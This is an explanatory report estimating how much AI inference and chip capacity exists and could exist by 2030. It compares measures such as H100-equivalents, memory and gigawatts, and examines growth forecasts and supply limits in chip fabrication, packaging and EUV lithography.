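# How much AI inference capacity will exist by 2030, and what limits it

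## What inference capacity is and how much is installed

Inference is running a trained AI model to produce output, whereas training creates the model. Inference capacity is the hardware available for inference, mainly accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Forecasters disagree about how many AI systems could run at once by 2030 and what determines that number, in particular whether chip factories, memory, electricity or money will run short first.

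Copying a trained AI model's files takes almost no resources, but every running copy uses chips, memory and power, so the installed hardware limits how many copies can run at once. Some arguments about AI risk assume that an advanced AI, once trained, could run in millions of copies, which is possible only if enough hardware is installed.

### How a model runs

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that average roughly three quarters of an English word. Its weights, the numbers set during training, are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the processor. To handle a token, the processor has to fetch weights from HBM and do arithmetic with them, and either step can be the slower one.

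Whether computation or reading from memory is slower depends on the stage. During prefill, the model processes all the input tokens in parallel and stores intermediate results for each in a context cache (engineers usually write "KV cache"). During decode, it writes the output one token at a time, and the processor must read the weights and the context cache again for each new token.

*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, works through an example in which one Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack runs Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights that take up 500 gigabytes when stored at four bits each. The rack's 72 GPUs together hold 13.4 terabytes of HBM, read it at 576 terabytes per second, and perform up to 720 quadrillion four-bit operations per second. Suppose that 100 users each send 8,000 tokens and want 1,000 back. On Epoch AI's formulas, prefill is limited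 by arithmetic, which takes about 100 milliseconds, while moving the data takes about 1 millisecond. Decode is limited by memory bandwidth, because each of its thousand passes has to read the weights again. One read takes 0.87 milliseconds, and all thousand passes take about 0.92 seconds including the users' caches, while their arithmetic would take 0.05 seconds at most.

Operators batch requests together because one pass through the weights serves every user in the batch. In this example it serves all 100 users, and a 101st adds very little time. A set of weights held in fast memory and ready to run is called a resident model, and each user's stream of work, with its own context, is called an instance. Many instances can share one resident model, but each needs its own context cache. For this model, a user's cache takes up about 280 megabytes at 8,000 tokens and about 4.5 gigabytes at 128,000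 tokens. With about 110 users at 128,000 tokens, reading the caches takes as long as reading the weights.

Larger batches raise a rack's total output only up to a point. Epoch AI puts that point at about 870 users for 8,000-token inputs and 130 for 25,000-token inputs, if the rack interleaves prefill with decode, as operators commonly do. Beyond it, arithmetic is the constraint and each extra user slows the others down. In *Inference Economics of Language Models*, Erdil (2025) models this trade-off more fully, adding network bandwidth and latency to the two limits above. For each language model, he derives a curve of the best attainable combinations of speed and cost per token. So the capacity of a given set of chips, even for one model, depends on how fast each user's output must arrive.

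### Four measures of capacity

The most common unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses the computing power of different chips as multiples of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database calculates the multiple from each chip's peak rate of eight-bit operations, so a TPU v7, at about 2.3 times the H100's rate, counts as 2.3 H100e. A unit like this is necessary because chip counts alone are very misleading. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Google received about 780,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2025, equal to 0.8 million H100e. For the third quarter of 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page gives about 800,000 TPUs, equal to 2 million H100e.

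H100e doesn't account for memory. The H200, an H100 with 141 gigabytes of HBM instead of 80, still counts as one H100e. Nvidia's B200 and B300 both count as about 2.5, although a rack of B300s holds 20.7 terabytes of HBM and a rack of B200s holds 13.4. This is a serious omission for inference because decode depends on memory. Epoch AI has begun to publish a separate index that includes memory and the links between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the world's capacity to run AI agents, as measured by that index, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for eight-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

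Gigawatts measure the power that the hardware can draw. They suit questions about grids and sites, and companies disclose them more readily than chip counts. But the amount of computing a gigawatt supports depends heavily on the age of the chips. Based on the rated power in Epoch AI's table, one gigawatt of bare chips equals 0.8 million H100e for A100s (the generation before the H100), 1.4 million for H100s and 2.1 million for B200s. Gigawatt figures also depend on whether they cover only the chips or the whole data center, which accounts for most of the disagreement between the published totals described below.

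HBM has to be measured by both its capacity, which determines how many models and contexts fit in memory at once, and its bandwidth, which determines how fast decode can run. The roughly 48,000 GB200 and GB300 racks that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 hold about 800,000 terabytes of HBM in total. That total doesn't account for arithmetic capacity, which prefill needs, or for how the memory is divided up. The division matters because a large model has to be spread over many chips with fast links between them, and it would not run on the same amount of memory scattered over isolated servers.

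Of the four measures, tokens per second is the closest to what users care about, but it also varies the most with the model and workload. Epoch AI estimates that the GB200 and GB300 racks, which make up about 40% of the world's supply by arithmetic capacity, can produce 20 billion output tokens per second with 8,000-token inputs, 6 billion with 25,000-token inputs and 500 million with 128,000-token inputs. The highest estimate is forty times the lowest, even though the hardware and model are the same. A larger model would lower all three.

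These estimates already allow for imperfect hardware. Epoch AI fitted its formulas to 111 benchmark runs on Nvidia GPUs and found that the chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic and 30% of their rated bandwidth. This reduced the estimate for a GB200 rack by a third or more, to 400,000 tokens per second. However, the formulas treat each request as a single exchange, while coding agents work in long sessions and repeatedly reuse the same cache. *About InferenceX* describes a newer benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis designed to capture this pattern. The long-context figure could change considerably depending on how much of the cache an operator reuses.

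### From chips sold to chips running

Whatever the unit, the same bookkeeping applies:

*next year's stock = this year's stock + deliveries − retirements*

The installed stock is all accelerators in place and usable at a given date. Deliveries are the accelerators shipped over a period, and confusing the two can put an estimate off by a large factor. New chips also can't be used until they are installed, connected and powered, so the stock in operation today is closer to the total that vendors had sold one or two quarters ago.

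No register of accelerators exists, so Epoch AI uses company accounts to estimate how many are sold. According to its *Methodology* for chip sales, it splits Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI computing among chip models, with the help of what executives tell investors, and divides each model's revenue by an estimated price. For Google, it starts from the AI revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, and estimates a price from production cost and margin. The Amazon estimates rely mainly on what the company has disclosed about one chip, Trainium2, and the Huawei estimates mainly on outside analysts. The count also includes AMD and the Chinese designer Cambricon, but leaves out gaming GPUs and smaller makers.

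By this method, vendors had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million were running at that date if chips take one quarter to go into service, or about 12 million if they take two. The evidence on the lag is thin. CoreWeave, which rents out accelerators, told investors in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and late in the year that it took weeks. But the lag between sale and service can be longer than that, because Nvidia can book a sale to a server maker well before any data center receives the machine. One quarter seems a fair middle assumption.

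Retirements currently affect the total much less than installation lag does. Epoch AI does not model them and assumes that chips last several years. In its quarterly table, the chips tracked from 2022 and 2023 total about 1.6 million H100e. Scrapping all of them would cut the end-2025 total by 8%, whereas one quarter of installation lag cuts it by 20%. Retirements would matter more relative to lag if deliveries stopped growing, because the large numbers of chips delivered in 2025 and 2026 will reach the end of their lives around 2030.

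The 20 million total is an estimate, and most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for individual chips span a factor of about two. The estimates are most certain for Nvidia, which makes over 60% of the total, and least certain for Amazon. One good outside check comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (H100 and H200) and 3 million of the following Blackwell generation through October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is 8% above Huang's figure for Hopper and 15% below his figure for Blackwell. Since a Blackwell chip counts as two and a half Hopper chips, the model probably understates Nvidia's computing power slightly. The most likely cause is error in the estimated prices, because a price estimate that is 10% too high yields a chip count about 10% too low.

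Satellite images and building permits offer a second way to estimate installed capacity. Epoch AI uses both in its separate database of data centers, which by September 2026 covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute, according to its *AI data centers* page. The database helps constrain estimates for the largest campuses, but it doesn't cover more than half of the world's AI compute.

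The sales data run past 2025, so the identity also gives a rough figure for the end of 2026. Vendors delivered about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI finds that quarterly deliveries have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace held through December 2026, vendors would deliver around 30 million H100e that year, bringing the total sold to about 50 million, with about 40 million in operation. No source has published this count. It is an extrapolation, but it is consistent with third-quarter TPU shipments, which were 2.5 times those of a year earlier.

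### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, or 5 million H100e, and Meta had about a tenth. Epoch AI also estimates that, since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

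The combined share of the five companies is more certain than the split between them. Nvidia tells investors roughly what fraction of its data-center revenue comes from its largest cloud customers, usually about half. Epoch AI also credits all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon, which brings the five companies well above half of the total. To divide Nvidia's sales among them, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership uses analysts' estimates, mostly from 2024, and checks them against each company's capital spending. By this method, Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025, Meta for 13%, and Amazon and Google for 9% each. Oracle's share is less certain because few analysts covered it, and the method makes no explicit allowance for chips smuggled into China. The companies that own chips are also not always the ones using them, since OpenAI and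 Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs.

### Why the gigawatt figures differ

Published estimates of the power of the world's AI hardware around the turn of 2026 range from "over 10 GW" to about 30 GW. The low figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates it to January 8, 2026. The high figure is derived from a finding that Epoch AI published eight days later and lists in its *Data Insights*, that AI power capacity was comparable to New York State's peak power use, which is around 30 GW.

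Most of the gap comes from differences in definition. The January 8 figure includes only the rated power of the chips. IT power also includes other computing equipment, such as ordinary processors and network switches. Facility power adds cooling and electrical losses, and Epoch AI estimates that a data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its accelerators. Much of the remaining gap arises because the January 8 count used Nvidia data that ended in October 2025. That count was just over 15 million H100e, while the total by the end of December was about 20 million.

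For IT power there is a handy conversion rate. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), translates into about 1.7 million H100e, or 0.9 million per gigawatt. To get there, as the *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains, it used the power that each GPU accounts for inside a working server. Putting every figure on the same date and the same 20 million H100e gives the following, by simple proportion:

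| Boundary | What it includes | All chips sold by end-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip power | Rated maximum of the accelerators alone | about 13 GW |
| IT power | All computing equipment, at OpenAI's ratio | about 22 GW |
| Facility power | Cooling and electrical losses as well | about 27 GW |

The last row is close to 30 GW, so the estimates hardly conflict, given how approximate "roughly twice" is. All three rows describe chips sold. For the 16 million H100e in operation, the facility figure falls to about 21 GW. The same calculation for the extrapolated stock at the end of 2026 suggests roughly 50 GW of facility power, but the true figure could be much higher or lower because the estimate relies on guesses about both chip efficiency and deliveries.

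## The case that growth continues near its recent pace

The simplest forecast for 2030 extends the trend of the past few years. Its supporters accept that chips, memory, power and money all run short at times. But they argue that investment has so far overcome each shortage that was supposed to stop the build-out, and that no input has reached a physical limit. They therefore expect fast growth to continue until something specific ends it.

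The best example for this case is 2025. Epoch AI found that HBM and advanced packaging, the step that joins processor dies and HBM into one unit, held back AI chip production that year. But suppliers expanded the supply of both quickly enough that, by Epoch AI's estimate, vendors delivered 2.7 times as much computing power as in 2024.

### The measured trend

The most cited growth rate is Epoch AI's estimate of 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. At that rate, computing power doubles every seven months. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the H100e that vendors sold each quarter, so the estimate measures growth in deliveries. The installed stock grows at the same rate only once deliveries have grown steadily for some time.

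3.3 is probably too high as a guide to the next few years. Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, and that jump makes the whole trend line steeper. The data also has no estimates for AMD, Huawei and Amazon before 2024, and the three supplied a quarter of the computing power in the table in the first quarter of that year. Including any earlier sales would flatten the line a little, though Epoch AI thinks the effect on the growth rate is minimal.

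*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, puts the growth rate since 2024 at about 2.5 times a year. In an earlier Epoch AI count, Nvidia's total computing power grew 2.3 times a year from 2019. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which together imply growth of about 2.2 times a year (1.7 × 1.3). A recent pace of 2.2 to 2.5 is therefore easier to defend than 3.3.

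### Why the trend could hold to 2030

The fullest argument for continued growth is Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind. It starts from a forecasting rule of thumb, which is to identify what has driven a trend and assume the trend will continue unless there is an obvious reason it can't. *AI in 2030* applies this rule to computing power, investment, data, hardware and energy, and finds no compelling reason for any of them to stop growing before 2030.

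A feedback loop connects these inputs. More computing power makes AI systems more capable, more capable systems earn more revenue, and the revenue pays for more chips. AI companies' revenues had been tripling every year, and at that rate they would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. Epoch AI expects installed capacity to grow by a factor of 2.3 a year while AI's energy demand grows by a factor of only about 1.6, which implies that each unit of energy will support about 1.4 times as much computing as the year before.

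According to the report, the trend holds "as long as investment keeps growing". The report lists three credible reasons growth could depart from the trend: investors could lose confidence or governments could regulate tightly, chips or energy could run short, and AI could begin to automate research on a large scale, which might speed growth up.

The energy part of the argument now looks the least accurate. Epoch AI expected AI data centers to reach 1.2% of the world's electricity demand by 2030, assuming growth of 1.6 times a year. That is a little over 40 GW, out of average world use of roughly 3,500 GW. The chips that vendors had sold by the end of 2025 could already draw about 27 GW at the facility level. Continued growth would take AI well past 1.2%, though even several times that share would be far below any physical limit on generation.

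### The AI 2027 compute forecast

*AI in 2030* extends the trend in each input as a whole, while Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, derives his growth rate from the supply chain. He wrote it in April 2025 as a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within three years. His production model is based on public information about chips and, with one small exception, doesn't depend on that scenario.

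The model multiplies the total area of AI chips that factories produce each year by the computing power per unit of area. He expected the area to grow by a factor of 1.65 a year and the computing power per unit of area by a factor of 1.35, for a combined factor of about 2.25.

| Year | Computing power per unit of area (H100 = 1) | Chip area produced (H100-sized chips) | H100e produced | H100e available at year end |
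|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.9 | 5.5 million | 5 million | 8.5 million |
| 2025 | 1.22 | 9 million | 11 million | 18 million |
| 2026 | 1.64 | 16 million | 25 million | 40 million |
| 2027 | 2.4 | 25 million | 60 million | 100 million |

Dean took the 1.35 from a historical trend reported by Epoch AI and checked it against Nvidia's plans. He expected Nvidia's Rubin GPU to come three years after the H100 and perform six times as many operations per second. Rubin also uses about 2.4 times as much silicon, so the gain per unit of area is 2.5-fold, or about 1.35 a year. The last row departs slightly from this trend because he raised the multiplier from 2.2 to 2.4, expecting AI systems to help design specialized inference chips. Without that increase, projected production in 2027 would be 55 million H100e instead of 60 million.

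Dean based the 1.65 on the slowest-growing inputs, and expected packaging and HBM to limit production together. Both had expanded about 2.5-fold in 2024. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, had announced that it would expand packaging 1.6-fold a year through 2026, and SK Hynix, the largest HBM maker, projected a similar rise in demand. Dean thought both would beat their plans and double output each year. He then divided by 1.2, because taller memory stacks and more complex packages would lower yields. His growth rate therefore assumes that the suppliers' plans were cautious, and it would be lower if they only met those plans.

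Wafers, the silicon discs on which factories print chips, were plentiful by comparison. AI accelerators used at most 3% of the output of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023. Even if AI's use doubled every year, it would take no more than about 40% of their capacity by 2027, so AI chipmakers could grow by taking over wafers that would otherwise go into phones and other products. This can't go on for long, because those lines were expanding by only about 15% a year. Dean expected wafer supply to slow the growth of chip production from 1.65 to around 1.25 times a year after 2027. The number of EUV lithography machines, which print the finest layers of advanced chips, affects how quickly new lines can open.

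Dean's forecast for the end of 2025, 18 million H100e, was close to Epoch AI's later estimate of 20 million. He gave no total for 2030, but his rates imply that production grows 1.25 × 1.35, or about 1.7 times a year. If it does so from 60 million H100e in 2027, the stock reaches roughly 660 million by the end of 2030. Even under this forecast, which many readers took as aggressive about AI, the stock would only about double each year on average over the five years from 2025.

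### What the rates compound to

Small differences in the annual growth rate become very large over five years. The table starts from the 20 million H100e that vendors had sold by the end of 2025 and does not subtract retired chips.

| Growth per year | Multiple after five years | H100e at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 391 | 7.8 billion |
| 2.5 | 98 | 2.0 billion |
| 2.25 | 58 | 1.2 billion |
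| 1.5 | 7.6 | 150 million |

The figure in the top row is over fifty times the one in the bottom row. Epoch AI's interval for the 3.3 figure alone, 2.7 to 4.1, gives a range of 2.9 billion to 23 billion H100e.

The bottom row is more pessimistic than it looks, because growth of only 1.5 times a year would mean that deliveries had stopped growing and spending on chips had fallen. If vendors deliver 30 million H100e in 2026, as the extrapolation in the previous section suggests, and the same amount every year after that, the total would reach 170 million by the end of 2030, an average growth of about 1.5 times a year. If spending on chips stayed flat instead, and each dollar bought 30% more computing power every year, the total would be about 290 million.

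Projections also depend on the starting date. In August 2026, *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, put the world's current total at about 20 million AI chips and projected that it would double every nine months, reaching about 200 million by the end of 2028. The 20 million appears to be Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2025, in H100e. If so, doubling every nine months from then would give about 320 million by the end of 2028.

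The fastest path, growth of 3.3 times a year, would need an implausible amount of power. If computing per watt improves 1.4-fold a year, AI data centers would go from about 27 GW to around 2,000 GW by the end of 2030. Dean puts the entire generating capacity of the United States at 1,280 GW. Growth of 2.25 times a year would need about 290 GW, or about 500 GW if efficiency improves only 1.25-fold a year, a rate closer to the one Dean assumed. The starting point matters much less. Stanford University's AI Index 2026 gives 29.6 GW for late 2025, according to Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*, and starting from that figure would raise these totals by about a tenth.

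### Is growth already slowing?

There was little sign of a slowdown through the third quarter of 2025. Vendors delivered 3.9 million H100e that quarter, 2.9 times the 1.4 million delivered a year earlier. The rated power of those chips only doubled, from 1.06 to 2.1 GW, because Nvidia was moving from Hopper to the more efficient Blackwell chips. The number of chips rose by a fifth.

The data for 2026 are less favourable. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the computing power of all AI chips sold to date grew 2.6-fold, whereas it had tripled over 2025. Combining that figure with Epoch AI's quarterly estimates gives the deliveries for each twelve months to June:

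| Twelve months to | H100e delivered | Growth | Chip power delivered | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 3.0 million | | 2.4 GW | |
| June 2025 | 9.0 million | 3.0 | 5.7 GW | 2.4 |
| June 2026 | about 20 million | 2.2 | about 11 GW | 1.9 |

The last row is a rough estimate. It is based on the assumptions that Epoch AI hasn't revised its figures for earlier quarters much and that the chips of early 2026 needed about as much power per H100e as those of late 2025. The second assumption is reasonable because most of the efficiency gain came with the first Blackwell chips. The later B300 has the same eight-bit computing power as the B200 but is rated at 1,400 watts rather than 1,200.

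Growth has slowed in both units, and more in H100e than in gigawatts. Part of the fall in H100e growth came from the end of the switch to Blackwell, and that part could reverse when Rubin arrives in volume. The slower rate is almost exactly what Dean and *AI in 2030* projected. The newest data count against growth of 3.3 times a year but are compatible with 2.25.

A single quarter's growth figure can be misleadingly high or low. According to Epoch AI, Google's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, raising their year-over-year growth from about 1.6 times to 2.5 times.

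Data center figures show faster growth in gigawatts, but they cover the fastest-growing parts of the industry. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.2 to 0.6 to 1.9 GW over two years, as Epoch AI reports, while OpenAI was increasing its share of the world's chips. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that 93 large AI sites grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. Companies are still building or expanding those sites, so they are bound to grow faster than the industry as a whole.

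The IEA's outlook is harder to reconcile with this view. The agency expects data centers of all kinds to add 120 GW by 2030, three quarters of it for AI. Adding that 90 GW to the roughly 50 GW that AI may reach by the end of 2026 gives 140 GW, about half of what growth of 2.25 times a year needs even with rapid efficiency gains. To sustain that growth, companies would have to bring power online much faster than the IEA expects. Growth could also slow sooner for lack of money. Epoch AI points out that AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, already takes most of the largest cloud companies' operating profits, and may not keep rising quickly after 2026.

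Inference capacity has recently grown faster than totals in H100e suggest. The 4.6-fold rise in capacity to run AI agents, mentioned earlier, comes from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes the workload behind the index used for that figure, in which each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. On this index, one GB300 is worth eight H200s. The 90% interval for the 4.6-fold growth is 4.2 to 5.1, although a GB300 reached only about half its predicted throughput when Epoch AI checked the index on the model Kimi K3.

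Epoch AI expects this growth to slow as well. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much inference capacity as those sold a year earlier, so growth in total capacity will tend to fall toward that rate. Epoch AI also estimates a smaller improvement from the next generation of chips, with Nvidia's Vera Rubin VR200 having about 2.2 times the inference capacity of a GB300. Another year of 4.6-fold growth would therefore require a much larger increase in the number of chips.

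## The case that chip fabrication and packaging set the limit

Chip output can grow only as fast as the slowest step in production. A company can build a data center in under a year, but the factories and machines that make advanced chips take several years to add. Supporters of this view mostly accept that AI companies will find enough money and electricity. They still expect a limit, because the chip industry will have used up its spare capacity by about 2028, and even very high prices won't bring new machines quickly.

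### From wafer to accelerator

TSMC builds up an accelerator's circuits on a silicon wafer layer by layer. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, projects a pattern onto it from a stencil called a mask, and then etches away or deposits material. SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from March 2026, says that a wafer on TSMC's 3-nanometer process goes through about 70 of these patterning steps, and that about 20 of them need EUV. (The nanometer labels name generations of technology, and smaller numbers are newer.)

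An EUV machine fires a laser at droplets of tin to produce light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. It exposes a field of 26 by 33 millimeters at a time, so it needs dozens of exposures to cover a wafer for one layer. Together, those exposures count as one EUV pass.

A saw then cuts the wafer into dies. In CoWoS packaging, TSMC sets the dies and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring, and mounts the assembly on a substrate. Testing comes last. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before.

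Adding capacity takes much longer at some steps than at others. Patel says a chip factory, or fab, takes two to three years to build. In October 2026, TSMC announced an extra 3-nanometer fab in Tainan, where it plans to start volume production in the first half of 2028 (张, *台积电法说会*, 2026). EUV machines can take even longer to get. Chipmakers are already ordering them for 2028, and some have asked about 2029 and 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Dicing needs far simpler equipment and doesn't appear among the reported shortages.

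Packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. A new supplier needs more time. GlobalFoundries agreed in October 2026 to make interposers for TSMC and expects to ramp up production in the first half of 2028. A packaging shortage can therefore hold back output for a year or two, while a shortage of fabs or EUV machines could last until the end of the decade.

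### What ran short in 2024 and 2025

The best evidence on which step limited output comes from Epoch AI. In 2025, four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies (those made on 3- to 5-nanometer processes). Epoch AI estimated these shares by calculating how much silicon, packaging and memory went into each company's chips, including those in inventory, and comparing the totals with supply in the months when the chips would have been in production. That supply was 3.2 to 3.5 million logic wafers and about 600,000 CoWoS wafers.

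AI designers bought 90% of CoWoS and HBM, so they had hardly anyone to outbid and could get more only when suppliers expanded. For logic, however, they could bid wafers away from makers of phones, PCs and network chips. The 90% share doesn't prove a shortage, because most CoWoS and HBM is made for AI chips, and AI designers would take most of both even in a glut.

The timing of the shortages fits this reading. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) finds that packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC's expansion then reduced their share to 80–85%, and HBM became the tighter constraint. The lower share is hard to reconcile with a full-year figure above 90%, but Epoch AI considers its quarterly estimates less reliable than its annual ones.

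### How much logic AI can take from phones and PCs

With a 12% share of logic wafers, AI has room to expand, but, as Dean expected, rapid growth would soon use up that room. If AI's use of logic wafers grew 1.8-fold a year, close to the recent pace of CoWoS expansion, it would equal 70% of the 2025 supply by 2028. AI chips also increasingly compete for the same production lines. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium 3 all use the 3-nanometer process, and SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia alone to take around 70% of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers by 2027.

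Some of the other customers would also be hard to displace. According to Patel, TSMC would rather allocate wafers to makers of server processors than to makers of AI chips, because it expects steadier growth from the processor makers. AI data centers also need those processors.

Phones are the more likely source of extra capacity for AI chips. Smartphones brought in 21% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and high-performance computing 68%, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. If TSMC switched all its smartphone production to high-performance chips at the same prices, revenue from those chips would rise by 31%. Accelerators make up only part of that category, so the gain for AI could be larger, perhaps a doubling, which is about one year's growth at the recent pace.

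Patel goes further and says that phones and PCs have no more capacity to give up. TSMC's smartphone revenue doesn't support that yet, since it still grew 10% in the quarter. But he is right that AI chipmakers will soon depend mainly on new fabs. TSMC expects its 2-nanometer capacity to more than double in 2027, and apart from the extra fab in Tainan, it is adding three for the 3-nanometer process, according to 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). One of the three, in Arizona, should start production in the third quarter of 2027. TSMC is also converting 5-nanometer equipment to 3-nanometer work, and Apple's move to the 2-nanometer process will free some of the older lines.

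### Packaging since 2025

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so the available figures come from analysts and suppliers. The table uses Epoch AI's benchmarks through 2025, then supply-chain figures from 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026). For 2028, it uses analysts' forecasts from 聯合新聞網's *台積電 CoWoS 產能擴產仍無法跟上 AI 需求 訂單外溢非台積電陣營*.

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Multiple of the year before |
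|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | about 2.6 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | about 1.9 |
| 2026 (planned) | over 130,000 | about 1.9 |
| 2027 (planned) | 200,000–260,000 | 1.5–2.0 |
| 2028 (forecast) | 260,000 | 1.0–1.3 |

TSMC has exceeded the growth rate of 1.6 times a year it had announced when Dean made his forecast. It originally planned only 110,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026. The 2027 range is wide because TSMC's reported target of 200,000 a month is a minimum, while the most optimistic suppliers hope for 260,000 a month one year earlier than the analysts do.

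Supply is still short. In July 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS packaging capacity "extremely tight" (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). By October, TSMC was reportedly considering raising CoWoS prices by up to 20% (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*). Testing has also become a bottleneck. Blackwell chips reportedly take three to four times as long to test as Hopper chips, and Rubin chips may take up to seven times as long.

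Some of the unmet demand is going to Intel, whose EMIB packaging replaces the full interposer with small silicon bridges embedded in the substrate. The analysts who forecast TSMC's 2028 capacity expect EMIB-T, a version of EMIB, to reach the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028, about a sixth of TSMC's capacity that year. Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) adds that Intel still has to deliver on time and win commitments from large customers, while TSMC leads in high-volume manufacturing.

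The research firm DIGITIMES forecasts shipments of 26 million high-end accelerators in 2027 and expects TSMC to package 85.8% of them, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. Amazon plans to use EMIB for part of its Trainium 3 output in the first half of 2027, and Google plans to use it for its TPU v9 a year later. The packaging firms ASE and Amkor will package some of AMD's and Nvidia's server processors, which relieves pressure on TSMC's lines.

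DIGITIMES estimates that demand for CoWoS packaging will average 180,000 wafers a month in 2027. If TSMC's capacity rises steadily over the year to between 200,000 and 260,000, it will average 165,000 to 195,000, so supply could roughly catch up. But demand forecasts tend to reflect what customers think they can get, so actual demand may be higher. Packaging could easily limit output through 2027, but it is unlikely to be the main limit in 2030 because TSMC and its rivals can expand it quickly.

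### Patel's EUV ceiling

Patel expects the bottleneck to reach ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, by 2028 or 2029. He starts from one gigawatt of data center capacity filled with Rubin chips. By his count, it takes about 55,000 wafers on the 3-nanometer process, 6,000 on the 5-nanometer process and 170,000 wafers of DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM. The rest of the calculation has five steps:

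1. The 3-nanometer wafers need 20 EUV passes each, or 1.1 million in total. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million, which implies roughly five passes for each of them.
2. One EUV machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which gives about 590,000 passes a year.
3. Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 machines per gigawatt of yearly chip output. Patel rounds this to 3.5.
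4. Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 machines. ASML adds 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and gradually more until it reaches 100 in 2030, for a total of about 700.
5. If all 700 machines worked only on AI chips, they could supply 200 GW a year.

The arithmetic is sound, and ASML's plans now slightly exceed Patel's figures. ASML (2026) expects capacity for around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, up from 44 shipped in 2025. It plans to add 30% in 2027 and is considering another 30% in 2028, which would bring capacity to about 85 and then 110 machines. Patel had thought ASML would only get a little above 100 by the end of the decade, even if its supply chain expanded very aggressively. In October 2026, ASML said these plans would not fully meet demand and that it was looking for ways to add more in 2028, according to IBTimes Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030*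 (2026).

If ASML holds output at 110 machines a year after 2028, chipmakers will have 730 to 780 by the end of 2030. Machines delivered in 2030 will contribute little to that year's chip output, because ASML ships each one in pieces and needs many months to reassemble and test it. Counting only deliveries through 2029 leaves 620 to 670 machines, enough for roughly 180 to 190 GW. Patel's figure of 200 GW is therefore reasonably consistent with the number of machines.

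His other inputs are less certain. He assumes 75 wafers an hour, about a third of the 230 at which ASML rates its current model. Factories run below that rating, partly because demanding layers need longer exposures and many machines are older. But if the average were 115, the same 700 machines could supply over 300 GW.

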